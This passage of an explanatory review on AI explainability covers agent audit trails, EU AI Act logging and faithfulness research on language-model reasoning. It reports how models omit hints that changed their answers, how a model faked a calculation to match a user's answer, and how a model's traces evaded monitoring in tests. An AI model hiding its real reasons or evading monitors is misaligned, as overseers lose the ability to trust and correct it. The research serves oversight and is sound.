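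Small differences in the ranking therefore deserve little weight. In a second example, an agent advises whether to buy Nvidia shares. The company's accounts score 0.70, economic indicators 0.68, the share price 0.67 and news 0.66. Anbalagan and colleagues conclude that the agent appropriately favoured fundamentals over news, but a gap of 0.04 is weak support for that.

#### What the scores measure

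Anbalagan and colleagues state that a score measures similarity, not cause. A score of 0.70 does not mean that a source contributed 70% of the answer, and the scores don't add up to 1. A source can score high because it resembles an answer the model would have given anyway, while a source that decided the outcome can score low because little of its content appears in the answer. Suppose a fraud database returns the single word "match" and the agent then writes three paragraphs about the applicant's debts. The credit report would probably rank first, even if the agent would have approved the loan without the fraud match.

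The researchers compare the separate program to a financial auditor who examines receipts instead of asking the company. They also stress that it gives the same scores every time for the same trace. Both are advantages over asking the model. But the scores, however repeatable, still measure similarity, while an auditor who traces payments is looking for something closer to a cause.

To test whether the ranking reflects what the answer depends on, they removed one source at a time and reran the agent. They did this for the career and investment examples and for a travel planner. The figures measure how similar the new answer was to the original, so a lower figure means a bigger change.

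| Example | Without the top source | Without the bottom source |
|---|---|---|
| Career | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Investment | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Travel | 0.75 | 0.89 |

In all three examples, removing the top-ranked source changed the answer more than removing the bottom-ranked one. This is encouraging, but a random ranking would produce the same result one time in eight. All the sources were mock tools with fixed data, and the test did not cover sources in the middle of the ranking.

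The paper also doesn't report how similar the answers are when the agent is run again with every source in place. Language models often word an answer differently on a second attempt, so a similarity of 0.91 might be ordinary variation. The similarity measure is also biased towards confirming the ranking, because a source that the answer quotes at length will rank high, and removing it will change the wording even if the recommendation stays the same.

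The career example offers better evidence, because removing the social media profile changed the agent's recommendation to data scientist. This is an experiment on the system, like covering the letter on an X-ray, and it supports a causal claim that the 0.74 does not. The result can still mislead if two sources contain the same fact. If the credit report and the account file both mention the missed payment, removing only one will change nothing, even though the refusal depends on the payment. A careful user would run the agent several times with and without each source, and also remove overlapping sources together.

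Re-running also lets people choose the answer they like. Anbalagan and colleagues describe a user who sees the answer the system gives without a certain source and prefers it. This is reasonable for career advice, but a loan officer could exclude accurate records until a friend's application passed. A lender that offered this feature would need to log every exclusion in the audit trail.

#### What the 50 participants showed

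Anbalagan and colleagues also tested the panel with 25 professionals who had worked on chatbots or similar AI and 25 students with coursework in AI. After guided sessions with all three examples, each person gave one thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether the ranked evidence helped them understand and trust the recommendation. Forty-six of the 50 (92%) gave a thumbs-up, including all the professionals. The four students who didn't said average relevancy and persistence were hard to interpret.

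Everyone saw the ranking, so the study had no comparison group, and the 92% can't show that the ranking helped more than an unsorted list of sources would have. The question also combined understanding with trust, and a panel can increase trust without improving understanding. The sample left out people without a background in AI, such as most loan applicants. Anbalagan and colleagues describe the study as formative and plan a controlled one.

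### Costs of keeping a trail

Detailed trails take up space. SpotMe samples ten screenshots every 30 seconds, which would come to 1,200 an hour if it kept them all. It reduces repetition by not logging a decision again when nothing has changed. PROV-AGENT can store a pointer to a large data file instead of a copy, but the pointer will no longer lead to the original data if someone moves or overwrites the file.

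A trail about a person is also a collection of personal data. The loan trail contains another customer's account number, which the applicant should not see when she asks for her record. Anbalagan and colleagues say a real system would have to control access and redact some sources. Recording can also affect people who are not part of the decision. One SpotMe participant worried that the system might use a private conversation with her husband if he came into the room while it was listening.

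A complete audit trail can be too detailed to be useful to the person it concerns. Kalo and Guha propose a chatbot that answers questions from the provenance record. They tested a prototype with six simulated users, and a language model graded the conversations, giving average marks of 4.2 to 5.0 out of 5 for correctness and 3.2 to 4.0 for engagement. No real users took part, so the marks are weak evidence of whether people would understand the answers. A chatbot may also misstate the record, so it should show the entries behind each answer.

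Some runs can't be repeated. The loan formula gives 75 every time, but a language model may respond differently to the same prompt, and its provider may withdraw the version the lender used. A trail with only the prompt and the version may therefore not be enough to recover what the model wrote. PROV-AGENT stores the response as well, so an investigator can read it without repeating the run. It also records settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

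### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some logging in high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation in use.

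Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For a credit model, the article leaves the details open. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide suggests logging each output with its context and giving datasets and training runs unique identifiers. Article 12 does not mention hash chains or other protections against tampering.

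Article 12 also does not say that the logs must explain a decision to the person concerned. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough for the article's own purposes when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is one reading of the law, but the loan trail supports it, because without the review entry nobody would know that the officer had not opened the letter.

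A system's provider and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the duty for users, and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the matching duty for providers. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Cyberday, a compliance software company, notes this for institutions that use such systems.

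These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The deadline for systems used in credit, employment, education and law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new deadline is 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

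The six-month minimum may be too short for someone who discovers an error late. If the applicant first learns of the missed payment a year later, when another bank refuses her, a lender that kept its logs for only six months could no longer trace the entry to letter L-881.

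## Language models' stated reasoning and internal computation

An audit trail can preserve every reason a language model wrote for a decision, but it can't show whether those reasons determined the outcome. Researchers test this by changing the prompt and checking whether the stated reasons account for the new answer, or by tracing the calculation inside the model.

### The trace, the summary and the justification

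Suppose the lender asks a language model to read each applicant's file and recommend a decision. The recommendation can come with three different accounts of how the model reached it.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Many current models write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The model computes its answer partly from this trace, so the trace can affect what the answer is. But for each token, the model also does a great deal of calculation that never appears as text. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, and a correct answer can receive the same reward whether or not the trace mentions everything that led to it.

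Most products hide the raw reasoning trace and show a shorter summary, which is usually also written by a language model. The summary can omit an important sentence. If it is based only on the trace, it also can't reveal an influence that the trace didn't mention.

If the loan officer asks "Why?" after the recommendation, the model writes a justification, which is new text that continues the conversation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59, and when asked how it got there, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the researchers found that it had reached 95 by combining the results of two different paths. One worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and the other estimated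 that the sum was near 92.

The justification is plausible because it describes a valid way to add, but it is not faithful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to add by a separate process, so nothing forced its explanations to match its computation.

### The hint experiment

Researchers can test a trace without looking inside the model. They plant a cue in the prompt and see what happens:

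1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted one, count the hint as an influence.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose traces mention the hint. For example, a model might answer B on its own but C when told that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If its trace gives only chemical reasons for C, it omits the hint that changed the answer. Even a rate of 100% would not show that the traces are complete, because they could omit other influences.

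Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). They gave models prompts with a built-in bias, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The bias shifted the models' answers but was not mentioned in their written explanations.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, they used six kinds of hint, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones, so length does not show that a trace is complete. When reinforcement learning made a model rely more on hints, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

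#### The 2026 measurements

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight (freely downloadable) models from nine families. The 498 questions covered 57 academic subjects and graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. The five hints that added text led models to switch to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The sixth hint only listed the wrong answer first, and it changed so few answers that Young left it out of the comparison.

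Two automated methods judged the traces. One asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether each trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other accepted any trace that contained certain words from the hint and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
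| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden tags list it as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By Claude's judgment, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B came second with 84.9%, though it uses only about a seventh as many parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

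The results depended heavily on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models according to keywords and panel (98.9%) and seventh according to Claude (68.3%). Much of the gap probably comes from traces that mention a hint without stating that it was used. A trace that mentions the professor's opinion, includes a plan to check it and then gives other reasons for the same answer passes the keyword test, but Claude could reasonably fail it. Similarly, if a trace mentioned an applicant's postcode once and then discussed only her debts, she couldn't tell whether the postcode had affected the decision.

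DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness score was 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% with Young's method. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment, so the newer figures don't show that traces have become more faithful since 2025.

The experiment could also count some accurate traces as unfaithful. Young compared one run without the hint with one run that included it. A model that was unsure between two options might have switched for a reason other than the hint, and a trace that didn't mention the hint would then be accurate. Repeating each run several times would show how often answers change even when the prompt stays the same.

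#### What the trace mentions and the answer leaves out

People who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the reasoning trace. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases from 12 open-weight models in which a hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the trace acknowledged the hint but the answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did.

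Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt required exactly one answer, which gave the models little reason to discuss anything else. Whatever the cause, an officer who reads only the recommendation will usually miss the influence. These experiments measured traces and answers, not the summaries that products display, so they don't show how much of the missing information a summary would restore.

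Models can also mention some kinds of influence more often than others. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A lender that checked only whether the traces mentioned misleading notes in its files could therefore greatly overestimate how complete the traces are.

Unfaithful traces also occur without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected traces that reach an answer through an undisclosed and plainly illogical step. To test whether the models could recognise such steps, the researchers asked each model to grade its own traces in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a step in all 13 questions where people had confirmed an error, but it also flagged one in 40 of the other 56, so this is weak evidence that it could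 tell bad steps from good ones.

### When an incomplete trace is still informative

Researchers who defend the use of traces reply that a trace can be useful without being complete. As Young describes their view, a perfectly faithful trace would mirror the model's internal calculation, but someone watching for dangerous behaviour only needs the trace to correlate with that behaviour. For example, a model that plans to delete a file may write that it will, even if it leaves out some of its reasons.

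This reply is strongest when the task needs the written steps. Young cites experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, reworded them or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the trace varied greatly between tasks. If a calculation is too long for the model to do internally, the intermediate results have to appear in the trace in some form, and an error in them will usually make the answer wrong. If the task is easy, the model's answer may effectively be fixed before it writes the first word.

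The hints in these experiments fall into the easy group, because a model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out. Many influences that would worry a loan applicant also belong in this group. A model needs several steps to compare her income with her debts over three years, but it can treat her less favourably because of her name without any intermediate steps. Its reasoning trace is therefore likely to be a better guide to the arithmetic than to any prejudice.

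Developers also can't assume that traces will stay as informative as they are now. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's traces reveal less about its behaviour than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its traces contain and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also concludes that developers need auditing methods that don't rely on traces.

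A change in model design could make reasoning traces even less useful as explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until no one could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable traces.

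### How attribution graphs work

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to explain a single output of a language model by examining the model's internal computation. Language models have attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which use many artificial neurons to process the information at each position. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons would explain little.

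The researchers therefore train a replacement model, in which *features* take the place of the neurons in the MLP layers. A feature is a unit that tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a word that starts with D. Training minimises

Σ ‖yˡ − ŷˡ‖² + sparsity penalty

where yˡ is the output of the original MLP layer l and ŷˡ is the features' reconstruction of it. The penalty keeps most features inactive at any one time. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. Like LIME, the method fits an easier model to a complicated one, but it imitates the internal signals of every layer and not just the final output.

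The replacement model imitates the original imperfectly. For Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. To explain the model's response to a particular prompt, the researchers add error terms for whatever the features missed and copy the original model's attention patterns, so that the output matches the original exactly. Matching the output doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same, as with ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS.

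The attribution graph is a diagram of this adjusted model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "say a capital" feature receives 3 from a "capital" feature and 1 from an error term. Three quarters of its input then has an explanation. The remaining quarter has none, because nothing in the graph leads into an error term.

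Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers prune the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explanation. They then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

The resulting graph is a hypothesis, which the researchers test by suppressing or boosting a group of features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output change as predicted. The predicted and actual effects of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse for effects many layers later.

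### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. In one, the model worked out the state first, as "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other was a memorised link, a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

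The researchers then changed one group of features at a time:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" features weaken, and the model names another state's capital |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model names something that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last result is especially convincing because changing the intermediate step was enough to change the answer to match, even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This confirms that the model used the step, but not that the graph includes every other influence.

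A medical example is closer to a decision about a person. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain and abnormal liver results, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. It had internally activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. The pregnancy contributed most to activating these features, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the features, the model instead suggested asking about appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, another possibility the model had represented internally.

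Another medical graph was less informative. The model recommended asking a tired, breathless man about chest pain and wrote a sensible rationale about acute heart disease. But few of his symptoms contributed to the features for that disease, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses.

Researchers can also use graphs to check a written trace. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' tests, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and multiply it by 5. When the prompt included a user's own answer of 4, the model divided 4 by 5 internally and presented the result, 0.8, as its calculated cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the supposed calculation changed to match. For an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model did compute the root, and a misleading suggestion didn't change its final answer.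 A hint experiment can detect that a suggested answer changed the outcome, while the graph also shows how the model worked backwards from it.

### How often the method succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight, by their own judgment, for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what the model was doing. Anthropic says that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits even for a prompt of tens of words, and a loan file can run to thousands of words.

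The method fails on several kinds of prompt. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns without explaining them, a graph shows what information moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature had marked option B as correct, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the right answer. The hint experiments also use multiple-choice questions, so a graph of an answer from those experiments could easily miss the most important step.

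Error terms cause other failures. When a prompt asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can decide an answer. For example, Haiku has features that make it say it can't answer, and familiar names switch them off. If one of these features fails to activate when it should, the model may invent a fact, but the standard graph won't include the inactive feature.

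The labels people give to a model's features can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could check exactly what each feature did on addition problems, and found that they had mislabelled many when they relied on text examples alone. They expect labels to be less reliable for vaguer concepts, which presumably include creditworthiness.

### Later versions

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that lets other groups use the method to draw graphs for popular open-weight models. In a joint review on the website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations report that several groups have reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Haiku, also uses Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin. The review stresses that each graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model added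 two particular numbers but not how it adds in general.

The review also complicates the account of 36 + 59. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs break this structure into many small rules, such as "6 plus 9 ends in 5", so the tool may have shaped the explanation. Neither account involves carrying the 1, so the model's justification is unfaithful under both.

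Newer methods also try to explain attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and add this information to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes ACC++, which needs no replacement model. It identifies the signals that make the model attend from one token to another, using a single run of the original model. This removes the risk that a replacement works differently from the original, although someone still has to interpret the signals.

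### Traces and graphs compared

| | Reasoning trace | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing extra, because the model has already written it | Training a replacement model, then hours of expert work per prompt |
| Access needed | The raw text | The model's weights and internal signals |
| Readability | Ordinary language, though often long | A diagram that experts have to label and simplify |
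| Faithfulness | Can omit a decisive influence without any sign of it | Experts can test each path, but much of the calculation stays unexplained |

Traces are easier to read than graphs, but they are not always short. In Young's experiment, the median length ranged from 827 tokens for one model to 3,818 for another. A graph's error terms also show where its explanation is incomplete, while a trace has no marker for what is missing. This makes graphs better suited to a developer investigating a recurring fault than to a lender explaining thousands of refusals a week.

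To investigate a single refusal, the lender can remove a suspicious document and rerun the model, as a user can with an agent's sources. Suppose the applicant's file contains a note that the branch manager expects a refusal, but only her debts appear in the model's trace. If the recommendation consistently changes when the note is removed, the note influenced it, even though the trace doesn't mention it. The lender can run this test without access to the model's internals, but someone has to suspect the note first.

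## What people ask for

What people learn about an AI decision depends partly on which questions they think to ask. Researchers have studied those questions by interviewing designers of AI products and by asking members of the public about imagined decisions. Most of the samples are small, and none of the researchers specifically recruited people whom an AI system had turned down for a loan or anything else.

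### The question bank

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and user researchers at IBM about what their products' users want to know. They first reviewed existing explanation methods and sorted the questions these methods can answer into nine categories. Each participant then chose a product, listed the questions its users asked, and went through cards showing the categories. Those who had time also ranked the cards.

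The interviews produced 170 user questions, and 124 of them fit the nine categories. Another 22 applied to only one product. The remaining 24 were about topics such as how the system changes over time, what a term means, and how other people have fared with the system. Liao and colleagues added these to their list and published it as a question bank for design teams. The table applies the nine original categories to the loan case.

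| Category | Example | What the designers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Why, why not | Why did the model decline her and not her neighbour? | Came up for every product and often ranked first |
| Input | Which past loans did the lender train it on? | Important when people start using a system |
| Output | What should the officer do with a score of 75? | Users asked how to make the best use of the output |
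| How | Which facts does the model use overall? | Important for quality control and for users who know about AI |
| What if, how to be that, how to still be this | Would she get the loan without the debt? | Only three user questions, and not ranked highly |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Repeatedly ranked last |

People usually asked "why" after a surprise, and they often had another outcome in mind. One designer worked on a tool that predicts which clothes will sell. LIME gave "boot cut" as the reason an item would sell badly, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better.

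Demand for "what if" answers may have been low only because few commercial products offered them at the time. Liao and colleagues point out that people may start asking for a kind of explanation once they know it exists. Several designers liked the idea when they saw the card. For example, a supply chain manager could change a recommended plan and see how the cost changed.

The low rank of performance is also questionable because the designers were speaking for their users. They disliked showing accuracy figures because laypeople find them hard to interpret and because a system may do worse on a customer's data than in tests. These concerns are reasons to present the figures carefully, but they don't show that users are indifferent to how often a system is wrong.

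### When people want general facts

Information about the AI's performance was much more popular when laypeople chose for themselves. In *Invisible Users* (2023), Jin, Fan and colleagues interviewed 32 adults with no technical knowledge of AI for the EUCA (End-User-Centered explainable AI) project. The participants imagined using AI to estimate the price of their house, check their risk of diabetes, decide whether to buy a self-driving car, or learn to recognise birds for an exam. The researchers gave them a purpose, such as deciding how far to trust the AI, and a set of cards that each showed one form of explanation. Participants could choose several cards at a time, and they made 248 selections in total.

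| Purpose | Sets | Most often chosen | Share that included performance figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide how far to trust the AI | 38 | Performance figures and the AI's output, 53% each | 53% |
| Check for bias | 20 | Feature attribution and performance figures, 60% each | 60% |
| Understand an unexpected prediction | 46 | Feature attribution, 61% | 43% |
| Discuss the decision with others | 38 | Feature attribution, 71% | 45% |
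| Improve one's own predicted outcome | 22 | Counterfactual example, 82% | 18% |
| Write a report | 14 | Decision rules, 86% | 0% |

People mostly wanted general facts about a system when deciding whether to rely on it, and an explanation of a specific output when it surprised them or they hoped to change it. This may also explain why the IBM designers ranked performance last, since many of their users had already adopted the product and were dealing with its daily outputs.

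Participants also cared about the data behind a model. Some treated the size of the dataset as a measure of the AI's experience and trusted a larger one more. Size is a poor guide if the data include few people like the user, and when checking for bias, participants asked whether the training data covered their own group. For the self-driving car, they wanted test results from a wide range of conditions, especially extreme ones.

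The choices show which forms of explanation people found suitable for a given purpose, but not how often they have that purpose in real life, because the researchers supplied it. Some participants also misread the cards. Only seven clearly understood that a "typical example" represents a whole class of cases, and two did not understand the counterfactual example. A popular card may therefore still be a poor explanation, and the only way to find out is to test what people do with it.

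In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) let people ask whatever they liked. Seventeen licensed drivers each watched six 30-second videos filmed through a car's windscreen. Two showed a crash, two a near-crash and two an uneventful drive. The researchers told participants that the car drove itself, although the footage came from cars with human drivers. After each video, participants typed questions to the "car", more than 300 in total, and a hidden researcher typed the answers.

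| What participants wanted | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To restore their trust after an incident | 23.9% | Was anyone hurt? |
| To learn what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | Is heavy traffic harder for it? |
| To check their own theory of what happened | 18.5% | Did rain affect the brakes? |
| To contest a decision | 18.5% | Why did it advance with a car in front? |
| To know the surroundings and the car's condition | 15.5% | What is the speed limit? |

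Participants often asked general questions after seeing a single event. One asked whether near-crashes like the one in the video were common with these vehicles. Explaining that one near-crash could not answer this, yet a passenger needs to know it to decide whether to ride again. Participants also asked an average of three or four follow-up questions for each main one. One person first asked why the car had moved into the centre lane, then how close the vehicle behind had been and whether the car could have used the right lane instead.

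The shares would probably differ for ordinary journeys, since four of the six videos showed a crash or near-crash. Participants also asked some questions only because they were watching forward-facing video and could not see the traffic behind the car or feel whether anything had hit it.

### Decision subjects, professionals and auditors

**Decision subjects.** Participants in the house and diabetes tasks were the closest to real decision subjects, because they imagined predictions about their own property and health. When they wanted a better result, they looked for factors they could control and ignored the rest. This supports giving the loan applicant advice about her debt, which she can pay off.

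People may want different information when they object to a decision. Jin and colleagues grouped two scenarios as conflicts between the AI's aim and the person's own. In one, an insurer used a participant's predicted risk of diabetes to set their premium, and in the other, a self-driving car made its passenger sick. Participants made 11 sets of choices for these scenarios, selecting feature attribution in 8 and the input data in 7. They chose input data in a larger share of sets here than for any other purpose. Eleven sets of choices about imagined conflicts are weak evidence, and a study of people contesting real refusals would be far more useful.

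People who use AI at work mostly wanted information that helped them decide what to do next. One IBM designer gave the example of supply chain managers who learn that a delivery will be late. They can do nothing if the cause is the weather, but a phone call may solve a smaller problem. Another designer, who worked on a system that helps doctors choose treatments, said that doctors dislike an AI that simply states its own rationale. Her team had the system search for evidence the way a doctor would, by looking for papers that matched the patient and showing what they reported about the treatment.

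Professionals also have to explain decisions to other people. For *Explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had developed or used AI systems, including former military staff and government scientists. Thirteen mentioned what others needed to understand. One analyst described giving a commander an answer without really knowing how the system had produced it. To avoid this, the analyst would change the inputs to see what affected the output, compare the result with a separate analysis, and refuse to use a tool that still made no sense.

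Many interviewees preferred this kind of exploration to another ready-made explanation. They also wanted to talk to people they trusted. Hoffman and colleagues list what people in nine kinds of role need, and six of those roles need access to the system's engineers or developers. A loan officer puzzled by a score might learn more from a short call to the person who maintains the model than from a SHAP chart.

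**Auditors.** None of these studies focused on auditors. The closest roles in Hoffman and colleagues' list are evaluators, buyers, policymakers and people who handle legal disputes over AI systems. Most of their needs were general, such as a description of the training data, an analysis of the system's biases and assumptions, and examples of unusual cases where it fails. Evaluators also wanted to be able to contact the developers when a system did something bizarre. The IBM designers similarly linked quality-control work with questions about training data and the system's overall logic.

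The list is best read as suggestions, because 18 people are too few to represent nine roles and almost all of them had worked in more than one. Hoffman and colleagues also found that people in different roles sometimes wanted the same thing explained in the same way. Preparing a separate explanation for each job title could therefore duplicate work and still miss what a particular person needs.

### People who did not want an explanation

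Only about half of the people Hoffman and colleagues interviewed said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Some did not care how a system worked or did not need to know for their job. One said they had never needed to understand the algorithm in detail. Others had given up on the available explanations. In one interviewee's experience, these either gave little information beyond the fact that the system used machine learning or were too detailed to help.

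Laypeople in the EUCA study were less interested in an explanation when the AI's prediction matched their own expectation. One said it would be a waste of time to check. In the driving study, too, people had few or no questions about the uneventful videos. When the prediction differed from their expectation, most EUCA participants wanted an explanation, but a few who were confident in their own judgment would have stopped trusting the AI, and others would have asked a human expert. One participant considering the self-driving car wanted to ride in it, because the obstacle was emotional and no information would remove it.

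Time was another reason. An IBM designer said that doctors most wanted software that did not interrupt their work, and that every extra explanation made this harder to achieve.

These reasons are understandable, but a decision that nobody questions can still be wrong. An officer who expects a refusal has little reason to check it, and a refusal based on another customer's missed payment looks the same as a correct one. Dropping explanations because few people open them would therefore be a mistake. Making them available on request would suit both groups better than displaying them permanently, and several EUCA participants asked to see details only on demand.

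### How much the reasoning matters

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 people in the United States to choose between three imaginary, equally accurate AI systems. The first could not accurately explain how it reached its decisions. The second could, but it reasoned in a way that might feel foreign. The third could too, and it reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would.

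For five of the survey's 16 tasks, a clear majority chose the system that reasoned like a person. These included advice on moral dilemmas, the allocation of scarce medical treatment, bail and military targeting. The survey also covered loan decisions, but the paper does not name them among the five. For weather forecasts and scheduling meetings, participants leaned towards the system that could not explain itself, and they were also especially likely to have no preference.

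The survey is an imperfect measure of the demand for explanations. Two of the three systems explained themselves truthfully, so a vote for human-like reasoning over foreign reasoning doesn't show whether people want to see the reasoning at all. Calling one system's model "thoughtful" and the other's reasoning "foreign" probably also influenced the votes.

A ranking exercise gives better evidence. Participants ranked six systems for allocating kidneys and for controlling a car in an unavoidable accident. Their top three all had explanations that were easy to understand. The third did not reason like a person, but users could modify its reasoning. Participants also rated, from 0 to 5, how much various qualities would increase their trust. Average ratings were higher for high-stakes decisions than for low-stakes ones, by 0.80 points for a clear explanation and 0.65 points for accuracy.

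The systems in the survey were equally accurate, so the results don't show how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. When Keswani and colleagues asked about accuracy separately, most participants considered it essential. A lender could not use these results to choose between a readable formula and a slightly more accurate neural network.

Participants also had to imagine the systems, and people may want different things from software they really use. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) instead collected feedback on mock-ups of explanations from users of Merlin, an app with over a million downloads that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Their answers are less hypothetical, but Merlin's mistakes seldom do much harm. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), another study of the app, describes it as generally low-stakes. Birdwatchers' preferences are therefore a weak guide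 to what explanations the same people would want from a lender.

### Do people want a visual audit trail?

*Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Meza Martínez, 2023) reports that users find static explanations insufficiently transparent because they cannot investigate the factors behind a decision. The follow-up questions about the self-driving car and the analyst's habit of changing the inputs fit this complaint. The people in these examples wanted to ask more or try something out. Some findings suggest that people would also welcome a visual record of how a system reached its decision, but a log of the loan refusal, however well displayed, would not let the applicant test what happens without the debt.

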